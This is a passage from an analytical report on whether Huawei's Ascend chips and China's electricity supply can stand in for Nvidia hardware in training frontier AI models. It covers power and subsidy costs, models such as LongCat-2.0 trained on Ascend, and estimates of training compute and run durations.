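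The newer 950DT may be much more energy-efficient at inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300 and about a third as much as a 910C. This is a modelled result that depends on the 950DT drawing very little power. A GB300 generates about three times as many tokens per second, so a 950DT must draw only a third as much power to match its energy use per token. If a GB300 draws 1.9 kW, like the chips in the earlier Blackwell rack, that leaves about 0.6 kW for the 950DT and its share of the system, less than half the 1.4 kW that each 910C draws in CloudMatrix. If a 950DT system also drew 1.4 kW per chip, it would use more than twice as much energy per token as a GB300.

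None of this applies to training, where the same authors estimate that one GB300 matches eight to ten 950DTs. If each 950DT draws a third as much power as a GB300, the Huawei cluster would use 2.4 to 3.4 times as much energy for the same work. At 1.4 kW per 950DT, it would use six to seven times as much. In both cases, China could supply the electricity more easily than the extra chips.

### Prices and subsidies

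In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the discount, but only to data centres that run on domestic chips, according to Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency*. The subsidies followed complaints from technology companies about the cost of running Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, according to China Economic Review. Both accounts draw on the Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people, so the subsidies are plausible but not well documented.

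The same report described Chinese chips as 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, presumably for inference, which the H20 suits. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the electricity price exactly offsets the difference. If the gap is 30%, the subsidised Chinese chip would be cheaper to power than the H20.

But electricity is a small part of what a training cluster costs. Goujon and colleagues count only power available at $80 per megawatt-hour or less. At $80, a chip drawing 1.4 kW all year uses about $1,000 of electricity, and the largest subsidy saves $500 of that. A 950DT card costs about $37,000. For a 90-day run on 50,000 chips, the electricity would cost about $12 million and the cards almost $1.9 billion. The subsidy may persuade a cloud company to accept Chinese chips for inference, where it pays for power year after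 year, but it is unlikely to decide whether a lab can train a frontier model.

It isn't clear that Chinese industry pays less for power than American industry. NineTwoThree, which otherwise argues for China's advantage, says without giving a source that Chinese industrial power costs slightly more per kilowatt-hour. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) calls China's power "cheap and abundant". Abundance matters more than price in deciding whether electricity can make up for weaker chips, because American developers could easily pay more for electricity if they could get it.

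### Could power stand in for chips within a year?

At 1.4 kW per chip, the power needed for different numbers of Ascends is modest:

| Number of Ascends | Example | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | DeepSeek's reported allocation | 23 MW |
| 50,000 | A cluster the size of Meituan's for LongCat 2.0 | 72 MW |
| 256,000 | The largest cluster Huawei says it is deploying | 370 MW |
| 1.5 million | Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 production | 2.2 GW |

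The estimate is based on CloudMatrix, and newer systems could use more or less power. It also appears to leave out cooling for the building. If cooling and power losses added 30%, the whole year's production would need 2.8 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest American AI site, Colossus 2, had 946 MW of IT power in September 2026. That is enough to power about 660,000 Ascends, or 44% of the 2026 estimate. A 50,000-chip cluster would need less than a tenth of that power.

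A cluster of 50,000 chips would add very little to China's electricity demand. 央视新闻's *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026) reported that data centres in Gui'an New Area, a development zone in Guizhou, used 3.37 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, or about 460 MW on average. That was 41% more than a year before, an increase of about 135 MW, which is almost enough to power two such clusters.

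Across China, internet data services used 89.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the same ten months, up 40.8% from a year earlier. Their average draw rose from about 8.7 GW to 12.2 GW, an increase of about 3.5 GW, which is more than all of 2026's Ascend chips would add. Those chips would use only about 3% of the average output of the wind and solar capacity China added in 2025.

Using more chips to make up for slower ones takes more parts as well as more power. Each CloudMatrix system needs 768 logic dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, and Huawei can't get enough of these parts. Doubling China's spare electricity would not let Huawei build more systems.

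China can turn extra power directly into computing in two ways, but neither yields much. One is to run the chips faster. By a common rule of thumb, power rises with roughly the cube of clock speed, because a faster chip also needs a higher voltage, so a 10% gain in speed takes about a third more power. If Huawei could speed up every Ascend made in 2026 by 10% and still get rid of the heat, China would gain the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, which is as much computing power as Nvidia makes in a day and a half. The other way is to keep old, inefficient chips running for longer. This is worth doing for inference and small experiments, but many of those chips are too slow or have too little memory for a frontier training run.

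American electricity shortages don't close the gap within a year either. Nvidia's 2026 output has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's, so shortages would have to leave 96% of Nvidia's new chips idle to make the two equal.

### When American power could become the limit

The United States nonetheless has a power shortage. At 1.9 kW each, the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 need about 11 GW of steady power, though not all of them will go to American sites. Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the capacity that American developers plan to add this year, leaving about 6 GW from other sources.

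Developers expect to add 83 GW of solar, wind and batteries in the year to May 2027, while total fossil and nuclear capacity falls by almost 4.7 GW (North American Clean Energy, *During the Past Year, Renewables & Battery Storage Added 61.3-GW*, 2026). More gas plants are on the way, but Taylor and Reolfi warn that a turbine shortage could delay them and that nobody knows how much of the projected demand from data centres will appear (*An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, 2026).

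Goujon and colleagues expect these bottlenecks to constrain American electricity supply through 2030. They think investment in advanced nuclear and geothermal power, long-duration storage and better transmission could ease them after that. Power might therefore hold back the United States more than chips do from roughly 2027 to 2030, and for longer if those technologies fall short.

China could use that period to catch up only if it had enough chips. Goujon and colleagues adjust for the 2.5-fold efficiency gap and find that their 280 GW is equivalent to about 110 GW of Nvidia-equipped data centres, which they still consider enough to match American computing in 2030. They name chip production as the obstacle. At 1.4 kW per chip, using all 280 GW would take about 195 million Ascends, or 130 years of production at the 2026 rate.

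Even the government's much smaller plans allow for more hardware than Huawei can provide today. According to Xinhua's account of the October briefing, the National Energy Administration expects computing's electricity use to grow by at least 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year until 2030, when it would reach 800 billion, or about 6% of national consumption. Each year's increase equals about 11 GW of steady demand, enough to run almost 8 million Ascends. Ordinary servers and other companies' accelerators will use some of that power, but Huawei's 2026 output would use less than a fifth of the increase.

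If power shortages do slow American labs before China has enough chips, the best US model would improve more slowly, and a Chinese lab could get closer to it without any more computing power of its own. A lab trying to train entirely on domestic chips in 2027 would not finish any sooner, because its schedule depends on how many 950DTs it can get.

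## Models trained on Ascend so far

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026, is the strongest evidence that a Chinese lab can pre-train a very large language model without Nvidia chips. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and they were almost certainly Ascends. Most other prominent models linked to Huawei either went through only a late stage of training on Ascend or were trained on other chips and only run on Ascend.

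The table shows the runs with the most published detail, starting with the one that reveals least about pre-training.

| Model | Who ran the training | Stage on Chinese chips | Chips | Parameters (active) | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A Shenzhen team that included Huawei | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MFU of 34% |
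| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | Training, stages unspecified | Chinese chips, number unspecified | 293 billion (30 billion) | None |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Pre-training onwards | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 285 billion (17 billion) | Throughput up 15% to 30%, no MFU |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Pre-training onwards | Over 50,000, almost certainly Ascends | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Over 1 trillion tokens a day, no MFU |

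### Adapted for Ascend or trained on it

To adapt a finished model for Ascend, engineers supply the kernels it needs and check that its answers are still right. FlagOS, a software layer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day, according to Chi and Xu.

Training is much harder than inference because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. In inference, separate copies of the model run independently, so a failed chip interrupts only the answers its copy was generating.

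MiniMax's M4 has been adapted to run on Ascend. At the launch event, Huawei's Hu Ting described a plug-in that connects Ascend to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, so that new models run on Huawei's chips with little extra work. The plug-in is for inference, so it doesn't show which chips MiniMax used to train M4.

DeepSeek's DeepInfer, which the company open-sourced on 1 December, is also inference software, used to serve DeepSeek's models on Ascend. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and a single answer then arrived at up to 138 tokens per second. Chi and Xu report that one card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. At that rate, a card would earn the September price of a 950DT in about three months, ignoring electricity, other hardware and idle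 time. These are good results for Ascend as inference hardware, but they aren't evidence of whether DeepSeek could pre-train a model on it.

A model can also run on chips it wasn't trained on. When Meituan released LongCat-2.0's parameters in July, Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, immediately confirmed that their hardware supported it, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026).

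### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,000 chips

In June 2026 a research team announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng, citing the Shenzhen government, listed the participants as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other Shenzhen research institutions. DeepSeek was not among them. The team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters rather than training only a small add-on, which takes less compute.

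*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the institute's AI Training Platform Team, describes how the team specialised V4-Pro in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The team first continued pre-training on documents about the subject, then fine-tuned the model on selected examples. The model's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

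For a lab planning to pre-train on Ascend, the efficiency figures matter more than the test scores, because each training step involves the same forward and backward passes as pre-training. With an open-source recipe, the team got an MFU of only 11.67%. It raised this to 34.22% by dividing the model differently, overlapping calculation with communication and rewriting slow kernels. That is slightly above the 30% Huawei's own team reported for Pangu Ultra MoE on older hardware, although the two teams may have counted operations differently.

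Before these improvements, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Combining partial results and parameter corrections took 25%, and passing data between pipeline stages took 19%. Sending tokens to their experts took less than 8%, which the team attributes to the CloudMatrix 384's fast network. Expert traffic was the problem Huawei's engineers had to work around in the Pangu run, so the newer system seems to relieve it.

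The model's attention mechanism was harder to speed up. V4 uses sparse attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text and ignores the rest. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the calculation time, and most of that was spent fetching scattered data while the arithmetic units were idle. The Ascend 950 can fetch data from memory in smaller pieces, which should help.

A thousand chips fill fewer than three CloudMatrix systems, so the run was a poor test of reliability. At the failure rate Meta had with Llama 3.1, a run of that size would stop about once every two days, and a run on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour.

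### Which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4

DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. When it released a preview in April, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, neither that report nor Huawei's statement made clear which stage of training used Ascend chips.

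Other accounts describe a smaller role for Ascend. Shen wrote in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026) that DeepSeek's V4-Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference. *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, cited media reports that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips with CUDA.

These accounts may be less contradictory than they seem, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into having the model generate attempts, which one reporter could call training and another inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think 16,000 Ascends, the number Liang Wenfeng reportedly mentioned to investors, could serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of its post-training. They find no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

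数智前线 suggests that DeepSeek also stayed with Nvidia because it was in a hurry to catch up with the frontier and already had Nvidia hardware and software that worked. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend the year before presumably strengthened that preference.

### The claim about GLM-5.2

There is no traceable primary source, such as a technical report or a statement from Zhipu or Huawei, for the widely repeated claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips for about $25 million. On 17 June, Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

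At September prices, the $25 million would buy fewer than 700 Ascend 950DT cards, far too few to pre-train a leading model in a reasonable time. It could conceivably be the cost of renting a much larger cluster for one run, but the figure has no source, so there is no way to know what it includes.

The evidence for an Ascend connection is stronger for GLM-Image, Zhipu's image generator, which appears in Shen's June survey of five models trained on local chips. Its inclusion suggests that Zhipu has some experience training on Chinese hardware. But image generators are usually much smaller than leading language models, so this is weak evidence about how Zhipu trained GLM-5.2.

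### Smaller pre-training runs

Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has confirmed it pre-trained its Seed-OSS open models on Chinese chips, as preparation for larger runs. They don't name the chipmaker or say how many chips ByteDance used, so the chips may not have been Ascends. The announcement doesn't cover Doubao, ByteDance's main line of models.

iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, has trained on Ascend for longer than most. According to 数智前线, it began working with Huawei in 2023 and trained all its Spark models on Ascend. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than 1,000 engineers worked on it at iFlytek's headquarters. Few labs could count on that much help. iFlytek is now building a second cluster, planned for about 30,000 Ascends, and put the first three phases into commercial use by June 2026.

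In October iFlytek released Spark-X2.6, which it says it developed on fully domestic computing infrastructure. The company claims results comparable to those of leading systems on several benchmarks. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, also said the model does better in real use than its public scores suggest (People's Daily Online, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and he would have less reason to make it if the scores were outstanding.

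China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in early December, is better documented in that both the type and number of chips are known. Chi and Xu cite media reports that the company used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for everything from pre-training to inference, along with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. In late November, China Telecom livestreamed the training system's status for three days, showing more than 8,000 Ascends at work. The stream is some evidence that the cluster exists and can keep running, but three days of streaming can't confirm that the entire training run took place on that cluster.

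China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chip, as Huawei had done for its own Pangu models. Ascend chips are good at multiplying matrices but relatively weak at vector arithmetic, which is used for tasks such as normalising values. The design changes, together with improvements to the training system, raised throughput by 15% to 30%.

At peak FP16 speed, the cluster equals about 6,500 H100s. Xing4.1 also uses only about a third as many active parameters per token as Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Xing4.1 is therefore evidence from a second company that Ascends can pre-train a sizeable mixture-of-experts model, but LongCat-2.0 was a much harder test.

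### LongCat-2.0

Meituan trained its model from scratch. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The active number varies from 33 billion to 56 billion from token to token because some of the experts pass the token on unchanged, so the model can do less arithmetic on easy tokens and more on difficult ones. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training took about 10^25 operations.

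According to the model card, Meituan had no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. If the error doesn't come back down, the lab has to roll back, or return to an earlier saved state, and loses the work done since then. Meituan's run evidently had hardware failures even though it had no rollbacks. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reported that the company used automatic fault recovery and could change the number of chips in the run as needed.

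Meituan also had to guard against errors that corrupt a chip's results without stopping it. These are hard to spot because computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Meituan wrote its own deterministic kernels, which produce the same bits every time they repeat a calculation. If two runs of the same step then differ, engineers know something is broken. According to 数智前线, a lab using Nvidia hardware can usually get such kernels ready-made.

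Meituan said memory was the main bottleneck. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model takes about 26 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. Meituan divided the work among the chips in six ways, including one designed for a 135-billion-parameter table of recurring token patterns. According to xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, the company had found that using those parameters for more experts instead brought almost no improvement.

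### Which Ascend did Meituan use?

Meituan described its hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialised AI chips. But Shen reported that a WeChat post by Meituan mentioned HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips. 数智前线 reported that the cluster consisted of 50,000 Ascend chips but didn't specify which Ascend model.

Chinese media and online commentators mostly concluded that Meituan used the 910C, according to xyzlabs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham argue that it used the older 910B or something similar, because Meituan said each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. The 910B has 64 GB and the 910C has 128 GB. Meituan's statement is also evidence against the Ascend 950, since every version has more than 80 GB.

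But the chip could still be the 910C, because some engineers count each of its two dies as a separate accelerator. *StrataCL* (2026) explains that each die has its own 64 GB of memory. *IndexServe* (2026) describes a 48-server system as having 768 "910C NPUs" of 64 GB each, while *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* counts the same configuration as 384 chips.

The network design also suggests that Meituan used the 910C. Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48, with fast links between the machines in each one, and said this raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910Cs, has 48 servers. Huawei's older Pangu cluster had no such links between servers.

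Meituan most likely used about 25,000 complete 910Cs and counted them as 50,000. Those chips would fill about 65 CloudMatrix systems, a small share of the 750 or more Huawei had shipped by the summer.

The dispute makes little difference to the cluster's computing power. Half a 910C has the same computing power as one 910B, so 50,000 of either have a peak of about 20 EFLOPS in FP16, equal to about 20,000 H100s. The total would be twice that only if the cluster had 50,000 complete 910Cs, which would contradict Meituan's remark about memory.

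### What Meituan left out

数智前线 quotes Meituan as saying that pre-training took a little over a month, though Tech Buzz China and Cunningham list the run's duration among the things the company didn't disclose. The reported duration fits the steady throughput that 杨 reported, more than 1 trillion tokens a day, at which 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. It also fits the 33 days that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated from the hardware.

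(The model card's "millions of accelerator-hours" fits less well. A cluster of 50,000 accelerators gets through 1.2 million hours a day, so a month's run would take more than 36 million. The phrase may just be loose wording.)

Meituan reported a 1.5-fold improvement in MFU and a 70% drop in daily failures, but gave no starting point for either and no absolute MFU. These appear to be the figures that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute to Huawei. A Chinese article summarised by xyzlabs gives an MFU of over 30%.

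The throughput provides a check on that number. At six operations per active parameter per token, processing 1 trillion tokens a day takes 3.3 EFLOPS, or about 17% of a 20 EFLOPS peak. The same method gave 14% for Pangu Ultra MoE, for which Huawei reported 30%. Meituan therefore seems to have used its chips at least as efficiently as Huawei's team. A published figure above 30% would be plausible if it were based on Huawei's way of counting operations.

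Meituan hasn't published the failure rate or the time lost to restarts for LongCat-2.0, so another lab can't tell how much spare time to allow for a similar run on Ascend. It did publish a related figure for its previous large model. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that the cluster was available 98.48% of the time while the company pre-trained a 560-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, but it doesn't say what kind of accelerators the cluster used.

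Meituan's claim is also limited to the training run and the deployment of the finished model. Meituan doesn't say what hardware it used for earlier, smaller experiments or for any models that helped prepare the data. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider the account technically feasible and internally consistent, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

### The best documented model and the US frontier

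LongCat-2.0 is the best-performing model whose pre-training on Chinese chips is well documented. Its successor, LongCat-2.5, came out in November at the same size and may well be better. *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* (杨, 2026) describes how Meituan fine-tuned models of this size on Chinese accelerators with under 80 GB of memory, but not where the company did any new pre-training. Baidu has reportedly trained versions of its Ernie model, including Ernie 5.1, on its own Kunlun chips, though fewer details are public.

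LongCat-2.0 is close to the best US models of early 2026 in coding, according to Meituan's own results. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 57.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2%. But LongCat-2.0 fell short of Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

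Independent results are less favorable. In July LongCat-2.0 was still missing from several major evaluations, including Artificial Analysis, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record*. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham later cited third-party benchmarks that placed it around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers did use it heavily, and by the end of June a preview version was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. But popularity there also depends on price, and users rated LongCat-2.0 below Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for coding, according to xyzlabs.

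LongCat-2.0 was already behind the US frontier when it came out, because it trailed Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's flagship by then. Stronger US models have been released since.

The best Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips are closer to the frontier. Kimi K3, released a few weeks after LongCat-2.0, beat Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text answers. If Moonshot's roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips were H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, its cluster had about the same peak FP16 speed as Meituan's. Moonshot could have gained an advantage by training in FP8, which Meituan's chips don't support, by keeping its chips busier, or by training for longer. It may also have built a better model.

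## How much computing a frontier model needs, and how long Ascend would take

A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about one to two months. The same cluster would need about 21 months for a training run as large as the biggest known American one.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in pre-training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

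The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations, twice as many as the forward pass, because the chips must calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on the parameters.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has about 48 billion active parameters and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 48 × 10^9 parameters × 35 × 10^12 tokens). Tech Buzz China and Cunningham get the same result and treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula leaves out attention and the routing of tokens to experts.

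Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. If it used 35 trillion, the same as LongCat, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham make the same assumption but publish 2.4 × 10^25, about 10% more, without showing the calculation. They may have included operations that the formula omits. The token count is a much bigger uncertainty. The total would be about 1.0 × 10^25 if Moonshot used only 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, and 4.4 × 10^25 if it used 70 trillion.

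Older Chinese models took far less computing. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 for both Kimi K2 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash, and Epoch AI uses it to get 1.0 × 10^24 for a DeepSeek model from May 2024. If the published estimate for K3 is right, K3 took 24 times as much as that DeepSeek model, a little over two years later.

### How large are the biggest US runs?

Leading US labs rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders infer the size of their runs. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 21 times the published estimate for K3.

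The 10^26 FLOP threshold, often treated as the entry point to the frontier, is a poor test of how good a model is. K3 used only about a quarter of that much computing, yet its further-tuned version, K3.1 Pro, scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. The threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above it to the government. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and projected that around 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027.

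Some strong US models have fallen below it too. Anthropic said in early 2025 that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted in Willison (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more pre-training data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably used less computing for GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

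US pre-training has picked up again since then, though nobody outside the labs knows how much of that came from larger runs. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its base models predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In the same data, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2.

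More computing and better methods both lower the prediction error, so these figures can't be converted into FLOP. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, gw (2026) suggests that both contributed. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research to a backlog of unused hardware.

OpenAI's fleet gives a rough idea of how large a training run was possible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and that about half of its computing that year went to research and development. A tenth of that fleet, running for 100 days at 40% of its peak FP16 speed, would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Half the fleet, matching the share for research and development,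 would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions.

Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives a somewhat higher figure, roughly 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. The largest US run so far could plausibly be anywhere from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27, and it's hard to be more precise from public evidence.

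### From operations to days

The time a run takes follows from the cluster's delivered speed:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × MFU × productive share × 86,400)

MFU accounts for idle hardware, the productive share accounts for time lost to failures, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

The table uses assumed values for the 950DT of 1 PFLOPS peak speed in FP8, 30% MFU and a 60% productive share. At these values, each chip does 0.18 PFLOPS of useful work, and 50,000 chips perform 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

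| Size of run | FLOP | Days on 50,000 chips | Days on 100,000 chips | Days on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, published estimate | 2.4 × 10^25 | 31 | 15 | 8 |
| The 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | 129 | 64 | 32 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 643 | 322 | 161 |

LongCat-2.0's training run provides a check on these assumptions. Blablová and Rahman list the Ascend 910B's peak speed as 0.376 PFLOPS in FP16. With that speed, 50,000 accelerators and the same two percentages, the formula gives 34 days for the run, close to the 35 days implied by Meituan's reported throughput. A 35-day run would use 1.75 million accelerator-days, which is about the scale given in Meituan's model card on Hugging Face, "millions of accelerator-days" for pre-training.

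The check is less reassuring for the 950DT, because Meituan's accelerators don't support FP8. A lab that trains in FP8 normally keeps some of the work in 16 bits, and that part doesn't benefit from FP8's higher peak speed. MFU measured against the FP8 peak could therefore be below 30%.

The figures for 200,000 chips hold only if efficiency doesn't fall as the cluster grows, which would be hard to achieve. At the failure rate Meta had with Llama 3.1, a run on that many chips would stop about every 15 minutes. To keep 60% of the time productive, the lab could lose no more than about six minutes to each failure, including the time spent redoing work since the last save. Splitting the chips among several smaller runs wouldn't finish a single large model any sooner.

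Some of the longer runs in the table aren't realistic options. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are probably a poor economic choice, because chips and methods keep improving and a lab that starts later can overtake one that has been training for a year. That rules out a Grok 4-scale run on 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Outside estimates usually put the largest US runs at three to four months, according to gw. In four months, 50,000 950DTs would do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of the threshold. Matching Grok 4 in the same time would take about 270,000 of them.

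If the largest US run is now 5 × 10^27, even 200,000 950DTs would need more than four years to equal it.

### Why the published estimate for K3 is longer

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a K3-scale run on 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The table gives 31 days. Both figures are based on 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the whole difference comes from the useful throughput assumed per chip. The 49-day estimate implies about 0.11 PFLOPS per chip, or 11% of the 950DT's FP8 peak, compared with the 18% used for the table.

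They don't list the inputs for this case, and the ones they give for LongCat don't quite reproduce it. An MFU of 30% and productive time of 40% to 75% would give a range of 25 to 46 days at 1 PFLOPS per chip. At least two other combinations do lead to 49 days:

- An MFU of 19% with 60% productive time. Huawei's Pangu team started from about that MFU before tuning its software, so this would describe a lab that is new to the chip.
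- An MFU of 30% with 75% productive time, but a peak speed of only 0.5 PFLOPS. This is what the 950DT would reach in 16-bit formats if it runs them at half its FP8 speed, as the H100 does.

Either would be a reasonable way to plan a first large run on a new chip. The table is closer to what an experienced team might get in FP8. Until someone publishes results from a large 950DT cluster, one to two months is a fair estimate for K3. Training could still take 146 days, the top of the range, if the software is immature and failures are frequent.

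By the same source's calculations, a lab could finish in 90 days with about 27,000 Ascend chips, in 30 days with about 81,000, or in around five days with 50,000 Nvidia GB300s. The GB300 figure is consistent with the source's estimate that one GB300 trains as fast as eight to ten Ascends.

A lab wouldn't have to wait for the 950DT, either. At 0.78 PFLOPS each in FP16 and the table's percentages, 50,000 complete 910Cs would finish a K3-scale run in about 40 days. That many chips would fill about 130 CloudMatrix 384 systems, and Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000. Getting enough of them into one cluster would be difficult, because the deployed systems are spread among many customers and already in use.

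### The final run is a small part of the cost

All these figures cover only one successful pre-training run. A lab first trains many smaller models to compare designs and datasets, and some of its larger attempts fail. It may also use existing models to write or rewrite training text (synthetic data). After the successful run, the lab trains the model on longer contexts, fine-tunes it and applies reinforcement learning. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say the final pre-training run may account for one-fifth or less of the total computing.

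Companies' spending also supports this. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending on research computing when they prepared to sell shares in early 2026. Epoch AI compared it with estimates for the models they had published and found that final runs took up a minority of the spending, as they had at OpenAI in 2024. These companies differ greatly in size and business model, so the pattern probably holds for other Chinese labs.

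A lab that is trying to catch up can skip some of the experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. But Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, despite having leaders to copy. Moving to Ascend also adds experiments, because a design that runs well on Nvidia's chips may run badly on Huawei's.

The six-times formula also omits reinforcement learning, which has become too important to leave out. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability measure, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Moonshot ran this stage for K3 inside 51 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which the model could safely try out tasks, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the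 Frontier*.

If the final run uses a fifth of a K3-scale programme's computing, the whole programme needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On 50,000 950DTs, that would take 154 days at the table's rate and about 245 days at the slower published rate. If the final run uses only a tenth, both times double. These estimates are rough because much of reinforcement learning is inference, which memory bandwidth limits more than arithmetic speed does. Smaller experiments, however, lose less time to failures than one enormous run.

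Tech Buzz China and Cunningham similarly estimate that a lab could run a K3-scale programme mostly on domestic hardware if it had 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for most of a year. The lab would probably have to design the model around Huawei's hardware and software.

By the same arithmetic, larger models would take much longer. A programme built around a 10^26 final run would need 5 × 10^26 in all, the same as the bottom row of the table. That would take nearly 11 months on 100,000 chips, with the final run accounting for only 64 days.

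### How many of the chips could one lab get?

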